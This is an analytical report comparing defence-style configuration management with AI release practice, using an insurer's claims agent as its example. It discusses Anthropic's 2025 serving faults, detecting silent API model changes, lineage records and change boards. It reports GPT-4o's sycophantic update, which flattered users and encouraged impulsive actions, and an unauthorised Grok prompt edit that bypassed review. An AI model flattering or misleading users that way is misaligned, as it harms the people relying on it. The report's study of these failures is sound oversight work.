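*The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) shows why accuracy can hide such changes. Let *p*₁₀ be the share of inputs that the original gets right and the copy gets wrong, and *p*₀₁ the share where the reverse is true. The inputs that both get right cancel out, so the original's accuracy minus the copy's is *p*₁₀ − *p*₀₁. For Clef this is 1.39 per cent minus 1.37 per cent, or about 0.02 percentage points. The two models have equal accuracy whenever these shares are equal, even if both are large.

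An insurer that switched to such a copy might see no change in its error rate even though some customers got different decisions. Decisions on doubtful claims would be the most likely to change. Clef-flash gave its preferred answer a probability below 70 per cent on about a sixth of the questions. Those questions accounted for all the answers that changed at 8 bits and 86 per cent of those that changed in the NVFP4 copy.

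Digests are also a poor guide to the size of a change. When Blagojevich and Sunderland restarted a vLLM server running the NVFP4 copy of Clef-flash, with the same files and settings, 20 of 2,400 decisions changed. Quantising the model to 8 bits on llama.cpp changed 21, and quantising it to 4 bits changed 139. Either quantisation would change the digest, but the restart would not. The researchers tested two related models on one type of machine, so the figures may differ on other models or machines.

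### Anthropic's infrastructure faults in 2025

The faults that Anthropic investigated in August and September 2025 are a harder test because they overlapped and affected a large commercial service. Anthropic runs its Claude models on chips from Amazon, NVIDIA and Google, and aims for the same quality on all three. It attributes the faults entirely to infrastructure.

The first was a routing error. From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had set up for a coming version with a much larger context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. The error affected about 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, sent more traffic to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16 per cent of requests were misrouted. Follow-up requests tended to go to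 the same server, so some users were affected repeatedly. About 30 per cent of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted.

On 25 August Anthropic deployed a misconfiguration to its servers with TPUs, Google's AI chips. A performance optimisation then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. Some users who asked questions in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the answer, and others got obvious syntax errors in code. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for three days and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic reversed the change.

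The remaining fault had a longer history and involved top-k, the operation that finds the most probable candidates for the next token. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that the TPU servers sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, and they added a workaround. This happened because the model computed probabilities in 16-bit numbers, but a default compiler setting allowed some operations to run in 32-bit, so different parts of the program could rank different tokens highest.

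In late August 2025 the engineers deployed a rewrite that corrected the mismatch, and they removed the workaround because they thought it was no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a compiler bug in a fast, approximate version of top-k, which sometimes returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Haiku 3.5 and suspects that it affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. It reversed the change for Haiku on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September, then switched to an exact top-k, which is slightly less efficient.

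Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic did not start investigating until late in the month, because the first reports looked like normal variation in feedback. Its evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The symptoms varied between platforms, and the top-k bug could disappear when engineers turned on debugging tools. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change.

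InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that outside engineers drew different lessons. Philipp Schmid of Google DeepMind asked whether the flexibility of three hardware platforms was worth it. Software engineer Mike Hearn pointed to an apparent lack of unit tests, which check small pieces of code separately.

A baseline would have needed the following items to cover the three faults:

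| Fault | Items needed |
|---|---|
| Routing error | Routing rules, load-balancing settings, and the context-window setting of each group of servers |
| TPU misconfiguration | Runtime settings and optimisations for each hardware platform |
| Top-k fault | Sampling code, compiler version and settings, and the workaround with the reason for it |

Anthropic evidently kept versions of much of this, since it could reverse the changes, but it said it lacked a clear way to connect users' reports to recent changes. If it had labeled each response with the server group, hardware platform and software release that produced it, engineers could have compared complaints by group, platform and release. This would probably have exposed the routing error sooner, because the bad responses came from one group of servers.

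The list would have helped less with the compiler bug, which existed before the rewrite exposed it. An entry for the workaround might have prompted someone to ask what else the workaround was doing, but the engineers already believed they knew. To catch the bug, they would have needed a test comparing approximate top-k with the exact version across many batch sizes.

Sometimes a thorough search for changes finds no main cause. OpenAI's team for Codex, its coding agent, investigated similar complaints that autumn. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team found several small issues and gradual shifts in behaviour, some of them encouraged by new features, but no large fault that explained a steady decline.

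### Naming everything between releases

The first premise should be easiest to satisfy between releases, when nobody is deliberately changing the system. An operator that hosts its own model can compute a digest for every file, record every setting and save a packaged copy of the software. Memory is an exception, because the agent changes it during use.

Even then, an unidentified factor can affect the output. Blagojevich and Sunderland started the same NVFP4 copy of Clef three times on the same machine with identical settings. The second and third runs differed on 4 of 2,400 decisions, but each differed from the first on 22. The server's automatic kernel tuning was probably not the cause, because the later runs reloaded the 110 configurations that the first had saved. The first run had also compiled part of its program afresh and processed a longer series of requests, but the researchers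 could not tell which difference, if either, mattered.

The unexplained variation affected less than 1 per cent of decisions, and llama.cpp, which handled one request at a time, showed none, so the premise is close to true for a self-hosted system. An operator can also give each server start its own identifier, like a serial number, so that investigators can at least group decisions by server start.

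A model's name is a much less reliable identifier when the model is rented. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists possible changes behind an API: the provider can fine-tune or quantise the model, replace it with a smaller one trained to imitate it, or change a hidden system prompt. Unless the provider discloses the change, the customer sees the same name.

Chauvin and colleagues developed a cheap way to look for such changes. Their program sends the single letter "x" every hour and asks for one token of output, along with the log probabilities of the leading candidates. These vary slightly between requests, so the program averages 24 hourly results and compares that average with the average of the next 24. The researchers monitored 189 endpoints, each a model offered by a particular provider, for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 involved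 open-weight models, whose users might expect more stability.

The test works only where a provider reveals these probabilities, as 23 per cent of the reachable endpoints on the OpenRouter marketplace did. It cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware, and it could easily miss a fault that affects few requests. Anthropic's routing error initially affected 0.8 per cent of requests. At that rate, a window of 24 requests would contain 0.2 misrouted ones on average.

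A customer that detects a change still needs the provider to identify it. The researchers asked four providers about suspected changes. Two did not reply, and the other two, Lambda and Nebius AI, declined to share details. So for rented parts, the customer can often record only a name and a time, while any record of the version stays with the provider.

### An identification list for the claims agent

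The insurer could write the following list for its agent as it was on 14 September. The list separates the payment tool, the tool descriptions and the model settings from scaffolding release 3.2, and adds the policy wordings, which change on their own schedule.

| Item | What to record | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Provider and snapshot name, "Alder-2026-05-12" | Digest of the weights; number format |
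| Inference stack | Time of each request; system fingerprint, if the provider returns one | Hardware, serving software, routing and kernels |
| Model settings | Version and digest of a file that gives every available setting, including temperature and reasoning effort | Settings that the provider does not expose |
| System prompt | Version 14 and its digest | The template that the provider wraps around it |
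| Tool descriptions | Version and digest of the full set | Any changes the provider makes in formatting them |
| Scaffolding, with the policy lookup and claims history tools | Release 3.2 and a digest of the packaged software, including its libraries | Little, if the package is complete |
| Payment tool | Its own version and digest | Little, if the package is complete |
| Policy wordings | Dated copy of the database and its digest | Little, if the copy is complete |
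| Damage estimator | Supplier, time of each call and a saved copy of the report | Version of the model and code |
| Fraud check | Interface version 2, time of each call and a saved copy of the result | Version of the model behind the interface |
| Memory | Saved copy and digest of the contents at the start of each claim | Whether anyone checked the contents |

NASA also recommends recording each item's owner, meaning whoever has authority to approve changes to it. For the parts that outside firms run, the owner is the supplier, but someone at the insurer should be responsible for deciding whether to keep using each one.

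The most serious gap for the £8,400 claim is in the damage estimator. If its saved report turns out to be wrong, the insurer can't tell whether the supplier has since corrected the error unless every report comes with a version number. The insurer could ask for version numbers when it renews the contract.

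## ML lineage tracking compared with configuration status accounting

Status accounting has to record whether anyone approved an item and where the item is running, because an identifier shows neither. The second premise of the argument for configuration management depends on status accounting. Machine-learning teams already keep detailed records, but most are designed to show where a model came from.

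### What status accounting must report

The Department of Defense expects status records to cover individual units as well as designs. For any serial number, a manager should be able to look up the configuration as designed, as built and as delivered, along with any later modifications. For software, the records should give the configuration on any date. They should also give the status and history of every change. *Program Configuration Management/Data Management*, a checklist for space programmes, includes the status of deviations and the progress of approved changes.

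These duties amount to four questions:

- Which version of each item has the organisation approved?
- Which version is each unit running?
- Which changes are still open, either because nobody has decided on them or because engineers have not finished installing them?
- Which deviations are in force, and when do they expire?

The answers can differ for the same item. If the insurer ran its claims agent on six servers and one missed an update, the approved prompt would be version 14, but that server would still be using version 13. The change would stay open until an engineer fixed the server. If the claims manager allowed payments of up to £15,000 for a week after a storm, that would be a deviation, and the limit in the functional baseline would stay at £10,000.

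Hardware buyers often get the details of each unit from the supplier. Boeing's *As-Built Configuration Data List (ABCL)*, a clause for suppliers, requires a parts list with every completed assembly at shipment. The list identifies the assembly by part number, revision and serial number. For each part inside, it gives the serial or lot number where there is one, the drawing revision, and the related engineering order, the document that authorises a design or a change to it. A reader can therefore trace a part in a particular unit to the decision behind it.

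Status records are mainly an index to drawings and specifications kept in a repository, and the Department of Defense requires the index to match their real status. Its handbook also mentions equipment that electronically identifies its own parts to technicians over a data connection. A server that logs the digest of its loaded prompt would do much the same. NASA recommends recording each item's stage, such as draft or under review, and expects both the buyer and the supplier to have a status accounting system.

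### Records of where a model came from

The damage estimator illustrates the main kinds of machine-learning records. Suppose its supplier starts with a public image model and fine-tunes it (trains it further) on photographs of damaged kitchens.

During training, an experiment tracker such as MLflow or Weights & Biases records the settings, the scores and usually the code version for each run. A data versioning tool such as DVC keeps the photographs in separate storage and puts a small file with their digest in the code repository, so one commit identifies both the code and the data. The supplier then enters the finished weights in a model registry, a catalogue that gives each model numbered versions and can link a version to the training run that produced it.

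Cryptographic signatures make such records harder to falsify. Under SLSA, a framework for securing software supply chains, the system that builds a file can sign a statement giving the file's digest, inputs and build process. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) describes research systems that extend this idea to training. One, AIBoMGen, produces a signed record of the datasets, software environment and file digests during training. Another, Atlas, uses secure hardware and public logs to protect its records.

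Model signing is simpler because it covers only the finished files. The signing tool from OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, computes a digest for every file in a model and signs the list of digests. A customer who verifies the signature learns who signed the files and that nobody has changed them since. The signature does not show that the customer's own managers approved the model, or that a server has loaded it.

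A bill of materials collects many of these details in one machine-readable list. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, began with conventional software and now also cover AI. SPDX has separate profiles for AI models and datasets, while CycloneDX can list a model as a component together with its model card, which describes the model's purpose, training and limits. Such a list is static, and *SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs* (Radanliev, Maple and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding records of what happens at run time.

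If the supplier publishes its weights on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, it can declare the original image model as the parent. *Model Cards* explains that the publisher enters the parent repository's name in a field called `base_model`, or several names for a merged model. The documented format includes only the name, without a commit or digest, so if the parent's publisher later replaces the files, the link won't show which version the supplier started from. Another field, `new_version`, links to a model's successor, and the site follows these links to the latest version. This helps people choose a model but doesn't show who has switched.

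Prompts have their own registries. Platforms such as Langfuse store each edit as a numbered version and let a team attach a label like "production" to the version its applications should fetch.

### Derivation, approval and installation

With all these records, the supplier could trace the estimator's weights back to the photographs and the public model. But the insurer's investigator would still not know which version assessed the kitchen on 14 September or who had decided to use it. A team can fully document a model's training and never approve the model for service, and a server can keep running an old version after managers have approved its replacement.

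Registry labels come closest to filling this gap, but they show only which version an application should load. A server that loaded version 7 before someone moved the label to version 8 may keep running version 7 until it restarts. The move also isn't evidence of approval unless the team has restricted who can move the label.

The table compares the usual functions of each kind of tool with the duties of status accounting. "Lineage tools" means experiment trackers, base-model links, signed build provenance and bills of materials. Deployment tools are the programs that install releases on servers.

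| Duty | Meets it | Partly meets it | Misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved version of each item | None by default | Model registries, prompt registries, model signing | Lineage tools, data versioning |
| Version running on each unit | Deployment tools, for the software they install | Logs of each run, if they include versions | Lineage tools, data versioning, registries, model signing |
| Configuration on any past date | Code repositories and data versioning, for files | Registries, bills of materials | Base-model links |
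| Open changes | Issue trackers and code review, for the items they cover | Deployment tools | Lineage tools, data versioning, registries, model signing |
| Deviations in force | None by default | Issue trackers, if the team enters exceptions with end dates | Lineage tools, data versioning, registries, model signing |

A team could record an approval or an exception in a note in almost any of these tools, but people would have to remember to write it.

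Most of the tools that meet the duties come from conventional software engineering, while platforms built for language models concentrate on prompts and monitoring. In *Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)*, Audrey Quessadda-Vial of the consulting firm PwC compared five of these platforms: LangSmith, Langfuse, Helicone, Braintrust and PromptLayer. She gave all five full marks for prompt versioning and for tracing, which records each step in a run. Three got full marks and two got partial marks for recording deployment state, which is a configuration's status in a particular environment. None got any credit for an immutable baseline of the whole configuration, or for seven related functions such as recording how the items depend on one another.

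Quessadda-Vial scored the platforms herself. The eight functions that every platform lacked are central to the configuration model she proposes, so platforms designed for other purposes were likely to score badly. Her lowest mark means a platform doesn't offer a function directly, but a team might still be able to build it from other features.

Azarang's survey was more favourable about version numbers, but it also found no platform that by default records a digest of the model, instructions, tools and settings together. According to both comparisons, therefore, operators have to build a complete baseline with verifiable contents themselves.

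### How complete public lineage is

Even records of origin are often missing or incomplete. Hugging Face's *Building a model card* says publishers don't have to provide a card. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) notes that the site has no mechanism for verifying a declared parent. Other people sometimes fill the gaps. In *Add metadata and improve model card*, Hugging Face employee nielsr proposed listing the parent and licence of another publisher's model.

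Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped the declared relationships among 1.86 million models on the site. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 recorded descendants, in a tree five generations deep, and some families reached nearly 40 generations. Documentation shrank with each generation, with a parent's card on average about twice as long as its child's. About 30 per cent of derived models had cards with phrases such as "automatically generated". The researchers could count only the relationships that publishers had logged, so the study does not show how many are missing.

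*We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer et al., 2025) reports that fewer than 30 per cent of Hugging Face models name a parent. An empty parent field can mean either that the link is missing or that the model was trained from scratch and has no parent, and someone has to check which. For *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), annotators searched model cards, repositories and papers for each model's parent, and entered "No" if its developers had trained it from scratch.

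Estimates of the share of models with no card vary. Laufer and colleagues found 33 per cent, while Horwitz and colleagues gave over 50 per cent in one passage and over 60 per cent in another. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024), an earlier analysis of more than 800,000 models, found that at least 36 per cent had no card and about 60 per cent had either no card or one without useful information about the model's origin. The higher estimates may therefore also count models with uninformative cards.

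In the same analysis, many of the informative cards listed only the original ancestor and omitted the models in between. After reading a random sample of 500 cards, the researchers estimated that cards named the actual parent for fewer than half of the 330,000 models with informative cards. That would be at most about a fifth of all the models.

Erfan and colleagues measured what a bill of materials contains when a program compiles it from a model's public page. They selected 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each and used a generator from OWASP, a software security organisation. The generator writes CycloneDX files and scores their completeness out of 100. The average score was 54.31 and the highest was 68.7. All the bills had the structure the format requires, but many details were missing.

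| Information | Share of bills that include it |
|---|---|
| Model name and version | 100% |
| Licence | 73.14% |
| Link to a version-controlled repository | 58.70% |
| Datasets | 39.35% |
| Training settings | 25.40% |
| Technical limitations | 16.74% |
| Link to a paper | 13.50% |
| Description with more than placeholder text | 0.22% |

Some of these gaps probably come from the generator. The field for intended use was empty in all 97,940 bills, and it is hard to believe that no publisher had described one. Erfan and colleagues accept that the generator's methods may affect which fields appear. Publishers' habits evidently matter too, because 65 per cent of models with a linked paper named their datasets, compared with 35 per cent of the rest. Nearly every bill had some text in the description field, but only 211 had a meaningful description, so an automatic check for missing fields would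 not have caught the poor ones.

### Reconstructing missing lineage

Researchers have tried to fill such gaps by inference. In *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) studied 317,133 language models. More than half of the entries for licence and for reuse method (such as fine-tuning, quantisation or merging) were empty. The researchers trained classifiers to predict the missing entries from each model's tags and configuration file. Adding the predictions raised the number of traceable chains of reuse from 31,795 to 131,788. The classifiers predict how a publisher modified a parent model, but they don't identify the parent.

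Ogawa and colleagues try to identify the parents from the probabilities that models assign to given texts. Fine-tuning a model on a task raises the probability it gives to the task's training examples, and models derived from it tend to inherit the increase. Let *S* be the average log probability per token that a model gives to the correct output *y* for an input *x*. For a task τ, the researchers compare a candidate parent *f* with a model *m* by averaging the difference over a set of examples:

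δ_τ(*f* → *m*) = average of [*S*_m(*x*, *y*) − *S*_f(*x*, *y*)]

If *f* is the parent of *m*, this value should be large and positive for the one task on which the publisher trained *m*, and close to zero for every other task. If *f* is a grandparent, it should be positive for two or more tasks. If *f* is a child of *m*, it should be negative for the child's own task, and this asymmetry shows which model descends from the other. The program scores every possible pair of models and finds the family tree with the highest total score.

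The method found the correct parent 74 per cent of the time on 25 experimental trees of seven or nine models, where guessing would succeed at most 17 per cent of the time. The researchers used the actual fine-tuning examples to get this result. They also assumed that the investigator has every model in the family and a complete list of the tasks, which would rarely be true of a commercial supplier's models.

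Access to the weights makes the problem easier. In *modelDNA*, Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) built a tool that reads 100 to 300 MB of a model's weights, compared with about 15 GB for the full file of a 7-billion-parameter model. It reads the same positions in every model of the same shape, so it can compare the values directly. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match, a 4-bit copy of Mistral 7B scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

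Bin Adil and Aamir tested the tool on 15 public models with origins documented by their developers. It identified the right parent in all 13 cases where the parent was among the eight candidates, and it made no false matches at its reporting threshold. However, the test was small. Comparing weights also cannot detect distillation, in which developers train a new model to imitate another's outputs.

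Such evidence can also be hard to interpret without a comparison group. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between certain weight statistics of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied deriving its model from Alibaba's. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, people argued about the number for days before anyone compared it with the correlations for unrelated models, which were roughly 0.3 to 0.7.

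Even a complete family tree of models would not record approvals. In Laufer and colleagues' data, the licence changed in about 15 per cent of 320,065 recorded steps from parent to child, often to a more permissive one. Some of these changes may break the terms of the parent's licence. The records show the parent model and the new licence, but not whether anyone with the authority to approve the change did so.

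### The case for joining up existing tools

Status accounting arguably needs no new kind of tool. The Department of Defense's handbook advises that, for weapons, commercial configuration and product data tools can supply all the necessary information. The data can stay in separate government and contractor databases, as long as authorized users can query them together.

An AI operator could do much the same with ordinary software. The insurer would keep a manifest in its code repository, a single file listing the version and digest of every item. Someone with authority would approve each change to the manifest. A deployment tool would install exactly what the manifest lists, and each server would log the manifest's own digest with every claim. An issue tracker would hold proposed changes and any deviations with their end dates.

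To find out what was running when the agent approved the £8,400 payment, an engineer would take the digest from that claim's log entry, find the matching manifest and look up who had approved the manifest. The manifest would serve as the product baseline, and none of the software would have to be specific to AI.

Quessadda-Vial argues that existing approaches cannot simply be combined, because each describes the system in its own terms. One agent framework may represent an agent as a graph of steps and another as a crew of workers with tasks, so their records have no common structure. This is an obstacle for an auditor comparing many companies, or for a company with agents on several frameworks. It matters much less to the insurer, which has one agent. A manifest only has to identify the files, not represent what they mean. Her argument therefore supports a shared format better than it supports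 the claim that a single operator lacks the tools.

Changes that bypass the manifest are a more serious problem. Suppose the agent fetches its prompt from a prompt registry by the label "production". A member of the claims team could then move the label to a new prompt without changing the manifest, and the server would keep logging the digest of a manifest that no longer described the agent. The insurer could prevent this by having the agent fetch the prompt by a fixed version number. It could also log digests of the prompt the agent actually used and of the contents of its memory at the start of each claim.

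### Testing the second premise

For the parts it hosts, the insurer can record at moderate cost which versions people had approved and which were running, as the second premise requires. The premise is seldom true by default, since most AI platforms don't automatically record who approved a deployment. The logs also come from the system itself, so somebody has to check them against the running software from time to time.

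For a rented model, the insurer's records would show that it had approved the snapshot and requested it by name on 14 September, but not what had handled the request. During Anthropic's routing error in 2025, customers' logs would have shown the approved model name even when a request went to the wrong server.

Better lineage tracking would not solve this problem. Even if the provider published signed provenance for its weights, a customer could not tell whether those weights had produced a particular answer. The provider and the customer might both keep excellent status accounts, as NASA recommends, and still be unable to connect their records.

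A possible remedy is to adapt Boeing's clause, which requires the supplier to deliver a record with each unit. A model provider could include an identifier in each response that refers to a full record of the weights' digest, the serving software and the hardware. It could keep that record confidential and disclose it to an auditor after an incident. Some providers already do part of this by returning system fingerprints, but customers generally cannot look up what a fingerprint refers to.

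The premise does not hold at all for the damage estimator. The service had no version numbers, so the insurer could approve it as a whole but not a particular version.

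## Change boards, code review and automated release checks

The insurer's records can show who approved a change to the claims agent only if someone had to approve it. The third premise of the argument for configuration management is that nothing changes without authorised approval. Defence programmes try to satisfy this premise with a written procedure and a change board, while AI companies rely mostly on code review, automated tests and gradual releases.

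### From proposal to verified change

In formal change control, an engineer who wants to alter a product first writes an engineering change proposal. The Department of Defense's *Instructions for Preparation of Engineering Change Proposals Utilizing DD Form 1692* (2018) require the proposal to describe and justify the change and to list its cost, the baseline it alters, and the items, documents and outside systems it affects.

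The proposer also classifies the change as major (Class I) or minor (Class II). A change is major if, for example, it affects an approved baseline or the product's safety, performance or compatibility with other equipment. Classifying a change correctly requires knowledge of the whole system. In a Department of Defense example, a contractor redesigns a circuit card whose documents it controls. The redesign would not be a major change by itself, but it becomes one if the new card needs different test equipment that the government is responsible for.

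Before the board meets, its secretariat does much of the impact analysis by sending the proposed change to everyone it would affect. These people confirm that the change is technically sound and commit to a cost and schedule. Some recent proposals for AI agents would compute part of this analysis from recorded dependencies.

The board includes specialists in fields such as engineering, logistics, training and contracting. The programme manager usually chairs it and makes the decision, normally without a vote. The other members advise and record whether they agree. The chair can approve the proposal, reject it or approve it with modifications, and whoever has final authority signs and dates the form.

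Work on an approved change begins only after the board issues a directive telling particular people what to do. According to the Department of Defense, a contractor must also wait for a change to its contract. The proposal states the change's effectivity, meaning which units will receive it and when. Managers try to limit the number of configurations in service, since each may need its own software, spares and training. Installation includes updating the manuals and drawings. NASA's *SWE-082*, guidance on authorising software changes, says that engineers should also verify each change before release and record the result.

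Suppose the insurer's claims team now proposes version 18 of the system prompt, with a clear instruction to refuse claims for damage from slow leaks. The agent would probably pass more of the doubtful claims to staff, so their manager would need to agree. An engineer would check that the damage estimator's reports describe leaks in terms the new instruction covers. After installation, the engineer would confirm that every server had loaded the prompt with the approved digest.

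The insurer's board would have less authority over a rented model. It could recommend changes to the provider and accept or refuse a new snapshot, but it could not modify the snapshot itself.

### Emergencies and temporary deviations

Formal change control also has a faster route. The Department of Defense's form reserves emergency priority for cases such as a hazard that could kill or seriously injure someone, or a fault that has halted software in service. A contractor typically asks for a technical decision on an emergency proposal within 48 hours, and on an urgent one within 30 days. It can send the proposal by email and submit the formal version within the next 30 days, but the decision still comes before the change.

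For a temporary deviation, the Department of Defense requires the contractor to identify every affected unit by serial number, lot number or a similar identifier. The contractor also rates the deviation as minor, major or critical. A critical deviation has a profound effect on safety and needs the approval of a commanding officer, who should grant it only in the most extenuating circumstances. Newer documents call deviations "variances", according to the Department of Defense's *DI-SESS-81883, Data Item Description (DID)* (2013).

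If a contractor keeps requesting the same deviation, either its manufacturing needs correction or the requirement is too strict. Similarly, if the claims manager asked for the insurer's temporary £15,000 payment limit after every storm, the insurer should probably propose a permanent storm rule to the board.

### How AI companies release changes

AI companies use several controls from conventional software engineering. In code review, another engineer reads a proposed change before it enters the main version of the software. An evaluation gate is a set of tests that a new version must pass before release. In a staged rollout, the company gives the new version to a small share of users and then to more. If something goes wrong, the company can do a rollback, which returns everyone to the old version.

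OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company checked updates to ChatGPT's models at the time. OpenAI first ran automated evaluations of skills such as mathematics and coding on each candidate. Experienced staff then talked to the model to judge how it behaved, which OpenAI informally called "vibe checks". Safety evaluations could block a release, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI used its tests for problems such as deception mainly to track progress. Finally, it ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and behaviour with those of other users.

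Agents complicate staged rollouts because an update can arrive in the middle of a task. According to the survey *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents*, Anthropic updated its research agent by running the old and new versions side by side and gradually moving traffic to the new one, so that agents could finish their work. Two approved configurations were in service during the transition, and only a version identifier in each run record could show which one had produced a given answer. The survey found many controlled evaluations of methods for building agents but less evidence from sustained operation.

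Code review, automated tests and staged rollouts cover most of the steps in formal change control. A code change comes with a description and a reviewer's approval, the tests provide evidence, and the rollout stages define its effectivity (when and where it applies). The tests can also measure how the changed system behaves, which gives reviewers information that a traditional board lacks. Impact analysis is covered least well, because a reviewer usually sees the edited lines but not everything that depends on them.

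Software is also much easier to reverse than hardware. The Air Force could not recall a missile configuration in an afternoon, but an AI company can often restore an earlier prompt in minutes, which limits the harm from a mistaken approval. However, restoring a prompt does not undo actions the system has already taken, and it would not recover the insurer's £8,400.

### Five changes in three incidents

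Three companies have published accounts of changes that made their AI systems worse. OpenAI described an update to GPT-4o, Anthropic described three changes to Claude Code, and xAI issued a statement about its chatbot Grok. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces the statement in full.

| Change | In service | Checks before release | Who noticed the problem |
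|---|---|---|---|
| Grok: edited prompt | 14 May 2025, for about a day | None known; someone bypassed the review | Users, the same day |
| GPT-4o: new version | From 24 April 2025; rollback began on 28 April | Automated evaluations, expert testing, safety evaluations, A/B test | Users and OpenAI's monitoring, within three days |
| Claude Code: lower default effort | 4 March to 7 April 2026 | Internal evaluations | Users, soon after release |
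| Claude Code: clearing of old reasoning | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | Human and automated code review, several kinds of test, use by staff | Users; Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the cause |
| Claude Code: word limits in the prompt | 16 to 20 April 2026 | Several weeks of internal testing | Anthropic, in broader tests during its investigation |

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the prompt of Grok's reply bot on the social network X, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. Grok began inserting largely unsupported claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects, such as why businesses find it hard to replace their software. The next day it appeared to work normally, according to *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*.

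xAI already had a code review process for prompt changes, and it said that someone had circumvented it. It promised extra checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, a team to monitor Grok's answers at all hours, and publication of the prompts on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. It did not say who had made the change or how they had got past the review. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised prompt change for an incident that February.

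xAI needed a technical barrier that stopped the bot from loading any prompt without a recorded approval. Automatically comparing the digest of the running prompt with that of the approved one would also have raised an alarm within minutes. A change board would not have helped, because a person who can bypass a reviewer can bypass a board too. Publishing the prompts is a less useful safeguard, since readers can't tell whether the bot is running the published text.

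OpenAI's update to GPT-4o combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in separate tests, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data. One was an additional reward signal (a score that training pushes the model to increase) based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

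OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. But none of the release tests measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's staff had been discussing it as a risk. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. OpenAI considered holding the update back because of these doubts, but released it because users had responded well.

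By Sunday 27 April it was clear that the model was misbehaving. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night as a stopgap and on Monday began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. It then added tests for sycophancy to its release process and promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even without firm measurements. It had not announced the update in advance because it expected fairly subtle effects, and it said one lesson was that no launch is small.

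A board might have helped here, because the release depended on a judgement about conflicting evidence. Under the defence procedure, the testers' representative would have had to record any disagreement. But the chair could still have overruled the objection, and the positive user data would have been just as persuasive to a board. OpenAI's new rule addresses the problem more directly by giving more weight to testers' doubts.

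Anthropic deliberately lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort to medium after tests showed slightly lower intelligence on most tasks but much shorter delays. The company explained the change in the product and later made the setting more visible, but most users kept the default. A change board that included people who deal with customers might have predicted the complaints, but it might also have approved the change after seeing the same test results.

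The bug in how old reasoning was cleared was much harder to find. It appeared only after a session had been idle for more than an hour, and from then on the agent kept only its most recent block of reasoning. It involved the interaction between Claude Code's context management, Anthropic's API and the model's extended reasoning. The bug also kept stored results from being reused, which Anthropic believes explains separate complaints that usage limits were running out too fast.

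Two unrelated experiments made the bug difficult to reproduce. One ran only on Anthropic's internal servers. The other changed how the product displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so even tests of the public version missed it. Board members reading a summary would have been unlikely to find a bug that several code reviewers had missed. A formal rule requiring test evidence from the exact release configuration would have been more useful, though it might not have worked. Anthropic has since said that more of its staff will use the exact public version.

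On 16 April, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited text between tool calls and capped final responses at 100 words unless the task needed more detail. In combination with other prompt changes, the line harmed coding quality. Anthropic found a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 through ablation, which means removing one line at a time and rerunning the tests. A test with too few cases can miss a drop that small. A change board or a rule in the release software could have required a broader evaluation before release. Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the prompt. For changes that might reduce intelligence, it has also promised gradual rollouts and soak periods, in which a change runs for some time before wider release.

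Because the three changes affected different users at different times, the complaints looked like a general decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March and did not resolve everything until 20 April. Effectivity records might have shortened the search. If a support engineer could see that the sessions with reported forgetfulness had all been idle for an hour and had all started after 26 March, there would be few possible causes to check.

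### The case for a board

One argument for change boards is their independence. NASA wants different people to propose and authorise a change. Code review formally meets this requirement, but a reviewer on the author's team often shares the author's deadline and assumptions. Someone outside the team has less reason to want the release and may question gaps in testing, such as a missing test for sycophancy.

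A board also makes clear who has authority to decide. Its charter names the members, and its directive records what they approved and when. In the claims case, the investigator would find the name of the person who accepted the risk of prompt 14. A review tool can record the name of the engineer who approved a change, but that engineer may have checked only the wording and lacked the authority to decide how much the insurer could afford to lose on wrong payments.

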